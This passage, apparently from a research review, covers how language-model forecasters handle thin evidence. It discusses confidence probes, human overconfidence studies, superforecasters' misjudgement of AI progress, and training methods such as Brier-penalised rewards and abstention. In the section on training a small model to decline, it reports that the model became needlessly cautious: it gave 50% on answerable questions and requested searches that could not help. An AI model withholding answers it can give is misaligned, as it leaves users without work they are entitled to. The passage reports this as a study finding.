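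To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change the model's activations. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this, mainly with Gemma 3 27B, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They took activations from the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted them at the same point after a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised it. The model therefore forms an assessment around the time it answers and uses it when later asked for its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that internal confidence also affects whether a model abstains.

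### Missing information or chance

Even a perfect probe for correctness would not show whether a forecast is likely to be wrong because of missing information or because of chance, so a forecaster could not use it to decide when to search.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) tried to separate uncertainty that more knowledge would reduce from uncertainty inherent in the text. The phrase "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, whereas "Vänern is" has many. If a small model was unsure of the next token but a much larger one was confident, the study treated the small model's uncertainty as reducible. Probes on the small model predicted where the larger one would be confident, with an AUROC above 0.9. Probes trained on Wikipedia scored above 0.8 on code.

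The larger model is only a proxy for what anyone could find out. If neither model had seen the result of an obscure council election, this method would wrongly classify uncertainty about the result as irreducible.

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) looked for more specific kinds of doubt in three models with roughly 24 to 31 billion parameters. They used words that express doubt or certainty, rather than right or wrong labels, to define four directions in the models' activations: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. Pushing the activations along these directions made the models hesitate, even on simple questions, so the directions affect behaviour.

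An overall score that combined these signals with the spread of the model's next-token probabilities predicted errors on reasoning and trivia questions with an average AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.67 for the spread alone. This modest gain doesn't show whether the "missing information" direction responds when someone removes information, because it comes from the combined score. The four categories also don't match the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty, since further research might or might not resolve conflicting evidence.

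Other studies use the same terms for different things. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) finds that clear and ambiguous medical questions produce distinguishable activations, and calls the ambiguity aleatoric. But the person who asked could usually clear it up, so for a forecaster it would count as reducible. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) estimates reducible uncertainty when a model answers from a supplied text, using internal signs of the model's reliance on the text, understanding of it, and honesty. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, notes that researchers mostly evaluate them by how well they predict whether answers are correct. This test cannot distinguish uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to chance.

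### What a probe may be reading

A probe can also predict correctness without detecting anything about the evidence. Suppose a model forecasts 50 questions about politics and 50 about companies, and gets 60% of the politics questions and 20% of the company questions right. A probe that detects only the topic would output 60% for every politics question and 20% for every company question. It would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.71, not far below the scores in the forecasting study.

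Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well such shortcuts work on their own. They trained a classifier on question text alone, encoded by a language model with 22.7 million parameters. Without access to Llama 3 8B, the classifier predicted whether that model would answer correctly with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. When they tested it on subjects absent from its training data in one of these datasets, ParaRel, its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58, while that of a probe on Llama's activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70. Much of the probe's apparent success had come from the subject, but it still clearly outperformed the text-only classifier. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) also finds that probes often fail on new datasets, but that a signal that carries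 over remains after researchers remove shortcuts in the answers.

The Eternis study lacks this comparison. Its controls included shuffled labels and reasoning length, but no classifier given only the question. The probe already reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. At that point, the activations are the same for every attempt at a question, so the probe can only be distinguishing between questions. It may be responding to thin evidence or, just as plausibly, to a question's difficulty or topic.

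One way to rule out question difficulty as an explanation is to compare two answers to the same question, since difficulty is the same for both. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with a 2.6-billion-parameter model on artificial logic problems. From the first 48 tokens of reasoning, a probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. But a language model that read the same visible text did about as well, so the text itself contained much of the signal.

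That comparison would not show whether a probe registers missing evidence in forecasts, because two answers to the same question also rest on the same evidence. Researchers would need to keep the question fixed and vary the articles. A probe that reads only topic or difficulty would give the same probability in every version. One that registers missing evidence should give a lower probability as useful articles are removed, in line with the fall in accuracy, and should hardly change on questions such as short-term share prices, where the articles never helped. Researchers could replace the missing articles with irrelevant ones so that the prompt's length does not reveal the change. If the probe's probability fell and the model's stated confidence did not, that would be direct evidence that the model registers the missing information but does not report it. Sarfati and colleagues' prompts,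 with one article removed or with none, already provide most of the material for this test.

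## How human forecasters handle thin evidence

People also misjudge how strong their evidence is. Psychologists have measured this error with coins and dice, for which probability theory gives the right answer, and researchers have used forecasting tournaments to test ways of reducing it. Their results are a more realistic standard for machine forecasters than perfect reasoning.

### Strength and weight

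Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time when someone spins it, but nobody knows which side. A person who sees five heads in five spins should be 88% sure that the coin favours heads, and so should a person who sees 11 heads and 6 tails. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of heads matters. The surplus is five in both cases, so the odds are 1.5 to the power 5, or about 7.6 to 1.

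In 1992, the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky published people's answers to such problems. The median answer was 92.5% after five heads in five spins, but only 64.5% after 11 heads in 17. Tversky explains in *Decision Under Conflict* (1992) that people focus on how extreme the evidence is, called its strength, and pay too little attention to its weight. With coins, strength is the share of heads and weight is the number of spins. People are therefore overconfident when a small sample points strongly one way, and underconfident when a large sample leans only slightly.

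In *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations* (2015), Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues repeated the test with real dice and money. They told 111 people at Durham University that one cup held dice with six white sides and four blue, and another held dice with six blue and four white. An experimenter rolled all the dice from one cup, and the participants bet on which cup it was. The team then calculated how likely each person thought each cup was from the odds they accepted.

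| Sample | Right answer | Median answer in 1992 | Probability from bets, ignoring caution | Probability from bets, allowing for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 92.5% | 93% | 70% |
| 11 to 6 | 88% | 64.5% | 80% | 63% |
| 3 to 0 | 77% | 85% | 88% | 68% |
| 10 to 7 | 77% | 59.5% | 71% | 60% |

The last two columns show two interpretations of the same bets. A cautious person prefers a likelier win to a larger payout, so someone who is only 70% sure may bet as a bolder person would at 93%. Once Antoniou and colleagues allowed for this, they found that people were underconfident even about small samples. People still neglected sample size, but much less. A small sample moved their probabilities about 6 percentage points further than an equally informative large one, compared with 21 points in 1992. So there is good evidence that people give too little weight to sample size, but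 weaker evidence that they are generally overconfident about small samples.

### Doubts that people act on but do not state

People sometimes recognize their ignorance in ways that their stated probabilities don't reflect. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, describes an experiment in which 184 people chose between two bets on a randomly selected share. They could guess whether its price would rise or fall tomorrow, or whether it had risen or fallen yesterday, without checking a newspaper. Someone with no other information has about a 50% chance of winning either bet, yet 67% preferred to bet on tomorrow. Most people therefore treated the reducible uncertainty about yesterday's price differently from the largely irreducible uncertainty about tomorrow's. Tversky suggests that they dislike betting on something that others already know.

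In another experiment, people answered quiz questions, stated their confidence in each answer, and chose between betting on the answer and entering a lottery whose chance of winning equaled that confidence. Unpaid participants bet on their answer 22% of the time when their confidence was 50% or lower, and 69% when above 75%. If they had believed their own figures and cared only about the chance of winning, they would have had no reason to prefer either option.

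However, this reluctance was a poor guide to accuracy. When people compared bets on their strong subjects, bets on their weak subjects and lotteries, all with the same stated probability of winning, they liked the bets on their strong subjects most. Those bets would have won 60% of the time, compared with 64% for bets on weak subjects and 69% for the lotteries. People recognized which subjects they knew little about, but they were more overconfident about those where they felt well informed.

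People also respond sensibly when told that an estimate is unreliable. Tversky and a colleague asked participants to imagine that observers had put the chance of an insurance loss at 1%. When the description said they could feel confident about the estimate, 46% thought the true chance was higher. When it said they could experience considerable uncertainty about it, 80% did. For an estimate of 90%, the share who thought the true chance was lower rose from 35% to 62%. Moving an unreliable extreme estimate towards the middle is usually reasonable, since such estimates are often extreme by accident.

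### Ranges that are too narrow

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three errors that researchers often confuse. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one actually did, overplacement is wrongly thinking one did better than others, and overprecision is being too sure that one's answer is accurate. Overprecision matters most for questions with little data, and researchers usually measure it by asking people for ranges.

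Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman, in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), asked people to answer numerical questions with ranges they were, for example, 80% sure contained the answer. The ranges contained the answer much less often than that. Some were only 40% as wide as they should have been, given how much people knew. If errors follow a bell curve, 90% ranges this narrow will contain the answer only 49% of the time. How narrow the ranges were depended heavily on how the researchers asked for them, so no single figure describes how much people overestimate their precision.

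Hu and Simmons (2023) tested whether asking people to consider every possible outcome makes them less overconfident. In ten studies, participants predicted sports results or other people's preferences. Some first gave a belief distribution, which spreads probability over the possible outcomes. This usually increased overconfidence, apparently by reinforcing what people already believed, although Hu and Simmons had expected the opposite. A forecaster can therefore produce a full distribution without taking its ignorance into account.

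Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people choose an answer and then list a reason for it, a reason against it, or both. Listing reasons against the answer was the only thing that brought their confidence closer to their accuracy.

Professional experience does not reliably prevent overconfidence. Griffin and Tversky (2002), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, cite evidence of overconfidence among doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial analysts. Weather forecasters, by contrast, make realistic forecasts of rain. They find out quickly and repeatedly whether they were right, while someone forecasting the collapse of a currency union gets almost no such feedback.

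### How a superforecaster approaches a data-poor question

*Superforecasting* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, describes how the best tournament forecasters work. An invented question can illustrate their method: will a small island state's only airline, which has just failed to pay its staff, stop flying within a year?

1. Decide whether the question is worth the effort. Tetlock and Gardner advise forecasters to concentrate on questions where work is likely to pay off, and to avoid those that are trivially easy or hopelessly unpredictable. Airlines usually show signs of trouble before they fail, so research may help here.
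2. Choose reference classes, meaning sets of comparable cases. Suppose 5% of small national airlines close in a typical year. Of 20 that missed a payroll, 5 closed within a year, which is 25%. The first group has a long record but includes many healthy airlines, while the second is a better match but has few cases.
3. Start from a base rate. A forecaster might treat the 5% rate as equal to one closure in 20 cases and add the 20 closer matches. That makes 6 closures in 40 cases, or 15%.
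4. Adjust for the details in small steps. The government now lends the airline money. If such loans are twice as common among airlines that survive the year as among those that close, the odds of closure fall from 3:17 to 3:34, and the forecast falls to 8%.
5. Update often. A leasing company then takes back an aircraft, which is twice as common before a closure, so the forecast returns to 15%. If the airline then keeps flying for half the year with no further news and the risk stays constant, the forecast for the remaining half should fall to about 8%.

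Superforecasters often do this by judgment, without writing down the odds. The calculation shows that the forecast depends on how often failing airlines receive government loans, and nobody has good data on that. If survivors received them only 1.2 times as often as failing airlines, the forecast after the loan would be 13% instead of 8%. Starting from the base rate prevents the forecaster from treating a vivid news story as all the evidence, but the choice of reference class still matters, since the two classes alone would have given 5% and 25%.

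### What the tournament trials found

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence between 2011 and 2015. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), by Welton Chang and colleagues, reports on the project's trials of a training course that took less than an hour and covered base rates, among other subjects. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than an untrained control group's, so a score of 0.20 would improve to between 0.18 and 0.19. The gain is useful for so little training, but small compared with the difference between a poor forecaster and a good one.

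In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues examined over 400,000 forecasts from the same tournaments and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. Less skilled forecasters tended either to confirm their first judgment or to make rare, large changes. Small changes are partly a result of skill, because a good first forecast needs less correction. An AI forecaster that copied only the small changes could stay close to a bad first forecast.

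Ville Satopää and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, divided forecasters' errors into parts to find out why some forecasters were more accurate than others. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low on average. Information is variation in forecasts that tracks the outcome, and noise is variation that doesn't. Superforecasters did better on all three, but lower noise accounted for the largest share of their advantage. Noise reduction also contributed consistently to the gains from training and teamwork.

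This division is especially relevant to questions with little available information. Forecasters can still avoid noise on these questions, and noise lowers the score of even an uninformed forecaster. Superforecasters might therefore keep some of their advantage when evidence is thin. But the published gains are averages across tournament questions, so they do not show how well training or superforecasting works on the questions with the least evidence.

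### Stating likelihood and confidence separately

Some organisations ask analysts to report both how likely something is and how good the evidence is. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for intelligence analysis, defines "very likely" as a probability of 80% to 95%. Analysts may also give a confidence level, such as "low" or "high", but the directive forbids combining it with a likelihood in the same sentence. Otherwise a reader could take "high confidence" to mean that an event is probable, even when the analyst is highly confident that its chance is only 10%.

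The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a similar system. Its 2010 guidance tells authors to base a confidence level on the evidence, including its amount, quality and consistency, and on how far it agrees. When authors can express uncertainty as a probability, they use a separate likelihood scale, on which "likely" means at least 66%. A finding can therefore be likely but rest on limited evidence.

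In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argue that officials often misuse estimates of probability. Their main case is the search for Osama bin Laden. In spring 2011, officials' estimates of the chance that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, and President Obama found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a decision-maker can always reduce such a range to a single probability. For example, someone who found estimates of 40% and 95% equally credible should act as if the chance were about 68%.

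On their account, a confidence level is most useful when it indicates how far new information might move the probability. A president considering a raid needs the 68% to decide whether to act now, but whether to wait for more intelligence depends on how much that figure could change. The relief agency faced the same choice when deciding whether to pay for a flood survey.

In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser split confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far the estimate would respond to new information. In one experiment, each had a distinct effect on how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. In another, people with little experience of assessing uncertainty consistently distinguished among the three when making political forecasts. These results support reporting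 the three separately, but people who understand a confidence rating may still be unable to give an accurate one. Calibration is normally tested by comparing forecasts with outcomes, while testing a confidence rating would require measuring how far later evidence moved the forecast.

### When superforecasters underestimated AI

In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment argues that people keep an advantage where data are sparse. It quotes its own Warren Hatch, who describes machines as backward-looking when little data exists and conditions are changing, and a superforecaster who lists "restraint (knowing when not to be confident)" among the hardest skills for AI to acquire. These are opinions, and superforecasters' own record on AI progress is evidence against a simple human advantage.

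In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that resolved first. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
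|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so the Olympiad result alone would prove little. But the superforecasters underestimated progress on all four measures. Someone who accepted all their forecasts would have put the chance of all four outcomes at 2.3% at most, and at only about 3 in 100,000 if the outcomes were independent. They were not independent, because the same advances in language models raised several scores at once, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

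Starting from past rates can produce this kind of error. No AI had won Olympiad gold, so a forecaster who relied on that record would have given a win a low probability, even though the record was weak evidence about systems that were improving quickly. As with the river that engineers had straightened, only the recent history was relevant. The lack of comparable cases was a reason to be cautious about predicting a breakthrough, but also a reason to give less extreme probabilities.

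A rule to expect faster change would not have worked either, because superforecasters and experts in the same tournament were both too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

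Group medians were more accurate than individuals by about one standard deviation, but they still did not beat trend extrapolation. Discussion helped less than one might expect. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate hardly changed either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

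### Language models on tests of strength and weight

Researchers have given language models some of the psychologists' tests. In one problem from the 1970s, about 45 babies are born each day in a large hospital and about 15 in a small one. Which hospital has more days on which over 60% of the babies are boys? The small one does, with about 55 such days a year compared with about 25 at the large one, because small samples vary more. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) reports that ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard chose the large hospital, while GPT-4 answered correctly. A model may have memorized the answer to such a famous problem, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it accounts for sample size elsewhere.

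*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) varied the quality of the evidence in a prompt. When the evidence was stronger, models' stated confidence and the consistency of their repeated answers both rose significantly. But the probabilities GPT-4o assigned to its words did not correctly reflect changes in how specific the evidence was or how credible its source. The result therefore depends on the measure of confidence.

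The coin experiments allow a rough comparison between people and models. If the share of heads stays the same but there are eight times as many spins, the logarithm of the odds should also be eight times as large. The formulas fitted to people's answers imply that it grew by a factor of 1.9 in the 1992 experiment and 2.5 in the dice experiment. The tasks differ, but the smallest language models that Li and colleagues tested on coin tosses also fell far short of eight. Some of the newest models weighted the larger sample almost correctly, so the best of them probably do better than most people when they can count the evidence.

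### Updating after news

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compares models with people on real questions. Its test, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs, each made up of a Metaculus question and a news article. A model forecasts from the question alone, then again with the article's title and headline. The researchers check whether the change in its forecast (up, down or none) matches the change in the human crowd's forecast over the same period.

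Six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters matched the crowd's direction in only 22% to 35% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three directions. Models trained to reason did better than ordinary versions, and asking directly for the direction, without probabilities, raised the best result to 49%. The paper's abstract describes the models as often tracking the correct direction, but these figures offer little support for that.

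Giving the models every earlier news item as well as the latest did not help. It made the two larger reasoning models worse, partly because they predicted more rises when the crowd's forecast had not changed. Similarly, the small models in Lu and Zhang's experiment gave higher forecasts the more articles they read. Supplying the crowd's forecast did not help either.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. The crowd had at least 100 forecasters, who could read anything published between the two dates, while each model saw only a headline that the researchers had matched to a forecaster's comment. Some of the change in the crowd's forecast may have been unrelated to that article.

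Yuan and colleagues also conclude that the models changed their forecasts too little, but their measure of the crowd's confidence makes this hard to judge. Their formula leaves 50% unchanged but turns 90% into 70% and 100% into 73%. If they used it throughout, a model that copied the crowd's move from 50% to 90% would appear to have moved twice as far as it should. The formula does not change the direction of a move, so it does not affect their finding of low agreement on direction. But that finding applies to small models, and the larger models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026 all forecast better with evidence.

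The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by the psychologist Don Moore that compares people and language models on identical tasks. Both groups guess how other people answered survey questions and then estimate their own and others' performance, which provides measures of overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. The platform, which collects predictions of research results before publication, accepted forecasts for this study until 30 November 2026. The design can show who is more overconfident on one task, but testing how people and models respond to thin evidence would also require varying how much information they receive.

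Outside such experiments, people and machines rarely have the same evidence. De Neufville describes an AI agent that read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board, and says such agents can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. They can base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies, although they are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. An agent that can find and read local records may therefore not lack data on a question where a human forecaster would have to fall back on a general base rate.

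## Whether training and system design can fix it

Developers can try to make an AI forecaster respond better to limited evidence by adjusting its probabilities afterwards, changing what training rewards, training it to decline to answer, or using a formula for the final calculation. Most trials of these remedies used factual questions or events with plenty of coverage. They often show that a model's confidence has become more accurate overall, but they seldom show whether the model has learned to recognise when information is missing.

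### Adjusting probabilities afterwards

Platt scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, multiplies the log odds of the stated probability by a number α, adds a number β, and converts the result back to a probability. The developer picks the α and β that best fit past answers with known outcomes. An α below 1 pulls probabilities towards 50%, and an α above 1 pushes them away. Alur and colleagues' correction for hedging is Platt scaling with α set to the square root of 3 and β to zero.

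Platt scaling uses only the stated probability, so it adjusts equal probabilities equally. In the earlier example, a model gave every answer 80% confidence but was right 95% of the time with plenty of evidence and 65% with little. Platt scaling would leave every answer at 80%, because that is correct on average.

To separate the groups, the formula needs a measure of evidence as another input. If it could add another number to the log odds whenever evidence was plentiful, the best fit would give the two groups 95% and 65%. When the forecast is the probability of an event rather than confidence in an answer, the evidence should also change α. If the base rate is 20%, data-poor forecasts of 60% and 5% should both move towards 20%, but adding the same number to both log odds would move them in the same direction. A developer would also need many resolved data-poor questions to fit the extra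 parameters.

Terven and colleagues found the same limit with real answers. They asked the language model Qwen3-14B factual questions from the TriviaQA dataset, then had it judge whether each answer was true. Platt scaling, fitted on 500 other questions, improved the Brier score of these judgments from 0.314 to 0.189. The AUROC stayed at 0.779 because the ranking of the answers did not change. Fitting a similar formula on 8,000 more labelled answers made almost no difference.

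The correction also carried over poorly to different questions. When the team released only answers with a corrected probability above 65%, 77% of the released answers were right on TriviaQA, but only 37% were right on NQ-Open, another collection of factual questions. The grading exaggerates the shortfall because it required an exact match. A reviewer checked 62 answers marked wrong and judged 40 of them correct.

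A threshold can greatly reduce the number of questions a system answers. With the threshold at 85%, the system released 2 of 2,000 TriviaQA answers, although the same model answered about 45% of the questions correctly when it decided whether to answer. The trial did not include forecasts or vary the amount of evidence.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a question, and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so reporting doubt gains the model nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) has the model state its confidence, then subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward. A right answer given with 90% confidence then scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence, but only −0.01 at 10%.

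If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The model therefore earns the most on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Some other scoring rules, such as a logarithmic penalty, would not have this effect. With that penalty, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, which is more than the −0.19 that an answer with an even chance of being right would earn on average.

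Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. A third of the prompts contained both of the needed paragraphs, a third contained one, and a third contained neither. Every prompt had eight paragraphs, so the number of paragraphs did not indicate what was missing. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six datasets it had not been trained on.

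| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate model to estimate confidence | 63% | 0.07 | 54% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness with Brier penalty | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

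The model rewarded only for correctness had a calibration error equal to its error rate in both tests, as it would if it stated about 100% confidence every time. The Brier penalty removed most of this overconfidence on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy and no loss of coverage. On unfamiliar questions, the calibration error with the penalty was still 0.21.

This is close to a test of missing evidence, because two-thirds of the training prompts lacked something the model needed. But the main results pool all three kinds of prompt, so they do not show whether confidence fell when paragraphs were missing, or whether the model was underconfident on complete prompts and overconfident on the others.

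Forecasts are harder to train on, because the reward depends partly on luck. A forecast of 17% that a fair die will show a six is right, but whenever a six comes up, a higher forecast would have earned more reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* measured the effect with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One model learned from the correct answers. Another learned from outcomes of 0 or 100 drawn at random, with the correct answer as the percentage chance of drawing 100. The second model did nearly as well as the first in one run, but in another it ended up closer to a model rewarded only for using the right format.

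The thesis therefore trained its forecasters to match market prices instead of outcomes. This reduces the noise, but the training set was the 512 Polymarket questions with the most betting, and obscure questions rarely have a price reliable enough to train on.

### Better evidence or better probabilities

A trained forecaster may improve because it finds better evidence or because it estimates probabilities better from the same evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *ALPHABET*. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on 1,028 Polymarket events. The model searched a news archive at several dates before each event was settled, and each forecast earned a reward based on its Brier score. The trained model, AlphaBet, scored 0.626 on *Forecast-Dojo*'s scale of 0 to 2, compared with 0.731 before training.

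The team then saved the articles each version of the model had found and gave them to several forecasters that could not search. They also gave each forecaster the question with no articles.

| Forecaster | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air after training | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
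| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Better articles improved the forecasters' scores by 0.011 to 0.016. With the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by 0.058 to 0.060. Most of the improvement therefore came from the trained model's better probabilities. More than half of that gain was present even when the models had no articles.

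The test without articles is the closest to a data-poor question. Giving every outcome an equal chance scores 0.771 on the full *Forecast-Dojo* set. If the test without articles used the same questions, the untrained model did worse than this and the trained model did about as well. Training may have taught the model to spread its probabilities more evenly when it knows little. It may also have taught the model which kinds of outcome are common. Calibration figures for the test without articles would help separate these explanations.

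Training on several dates per event seems to help most when evidence is still scarce. Compared with a version trained on one date per event, AlphaBet scored 0.072 better on forecasts made more than 14 days before the event was settled, and 0.017 better on those made in the last three days. A model trained on several dates gets the same question with different amounts of news, so its training includes feedback on how confident its forecasts should be at each stage.

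The way training handles rewards can undo these gains. A popular method compares several attempts at the same question and divides each reward by the spread of rewards among them. Ye and colleagues prove that this division can change which forecast training favours. According to their formula, if the attempts vary slightly around a correct forecast of 80%, training moves them towards about 94%, because the division squares the odds, from 4:1 to 16:1. In their experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme and worsened the Brier score but hardly changed accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

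AlphaBet gives a forecast on every question, so it loses no coverage. But training can also discourage research. Ye and colleagues trained the same model with OpenForecaster, an earlier method that uses articles chosen in advance. The model's tool calls fell from 12.4 to 8.3 per forecast, and its *Forecast-Dojo* score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765. On an obscure question, an agent that does less research might stop before it finds the one useful article.

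### Training a small model to decline

Aggarwal trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to decline unpredictable questions, using 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unpredictable cases came with a detailed panel of useless figures. Each had a counterpart whose panel settled the question, so the model could not succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel.

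The trained model never gave a forecast on the original 40 price questions, however much data it saw. But telling the larger models to judge predictability first had already cut their forecast rate from 54.0% to 10.2%, without any training.

The model learned to decline questions it could not answer, rather than questions about the future in general. In a separate test, it declined none of 48 answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now would ring before the hour. It declined all 54 unanswerable questions about the present, such as what number a covered die was showing. In 39 of those 54 cases, someone could have reduced the uncertainty, for example by lifting the cover, but the test did not show whether the model could tell when more information would help.

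Training also made the model needlessly cautious. The correct answer was "yes" for 11 of the price questions that the data could answer. The model gave exactly 50% for 4 of them when given two prices, and for 9 when given the full panel, often after correctly reasoning that the answer was "yes".

The training failed when the prompt asked only for a decision and a probability, which left no room to reason. The main trained model wrote no reasoning in any of its 288 responses to this prompt. Across all the trained versions, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%. Most versions still avoided forecasting unpredictable events, but often by requesting a search that could not help. One version, trained on 516 of the cases, gave a probability for all 48 unpredictable cryptocurrency and weather questions that came with the most data, and its forecasts were on average 18.5 percentage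 points from 50%.

Like Aggarwal's earlier experiments, this trial mainly tested irreducible uncertainty, so it does not show how the trained model would handle a question with little available data, such as one about an obscure council election.

### Learning which answers to withhold

For factual questions, a developer can either train the answering model to abstain or leave that model unchanged and train a separate selector to withhold doubtful answers. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches with Qwen3-14B. Their selector takes the question and the answer as input, so unlike Platt scaling, it can give different scores to two answers in which the model is equally confident. The table combines results at confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%. The strict grading described earlier makes all the risk figures too high.

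| System | Coverage, TriviaQA | Risk, TriviaQA | Coverage, NQ-Open | Risk, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Platt-scaled filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Best model trained to abstain | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector released more answers than the Platt-scaled filter and made fewer errors. But it was trained only on TriviaQA, and on NQ-Open it still released so many wrong answers that a system that always abstained would have scored better. A forecaster facing an unfamiliar, obscure subject would be in a similar position.

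The models trained to abstain varied too much between runs to show which training method worked best. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same question. If every attempt gives an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their rewards by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change. The model learns from the threshold only if it abstains on some attempts.

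Training a model to abstain may also lower its risk, the error rate among the answers it gives, by making those answers more accurate, even if the model gets no better at choosing what to withhold. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a selector withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, a risk of 23%. If a model trained to abstain declines the same 30 questions but has also learned to answer four more of the others correctly, its risk is 17%.

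In a study of abstention, Zhang and colleagues found this pattern across three models and three sets of factual questions. They compared TruthRL, a method that trains a model to abstain, with a selector that withholds an answer when the model's repeated answers to a question vary widely in meaning. The original model had answered about 84% of the questions TruthRL declined incorrectly, compared with about 85% of those the selector withheld. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

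The team then trained models only for accuracy and used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. At the same coverage as TruthRL, this system's risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its developer can also change the threshold for withholding answers at any time. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases.

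PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, is the closest these tests come to data-poor questions. With the standard reward for abstaining, the TruthRL models answered 20% to 43% of PopQA questions and 73% to 90% of TriviaQA questions, so they declined more often where they knew less. The answers they gave were still wrong more often on PopQA (28% to 31%) than on TriviaQA (11% to 16%). This is partly because the reward favors answering whenever an answer has more than a 50% chance of being right.

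### Combining evidence outside the model

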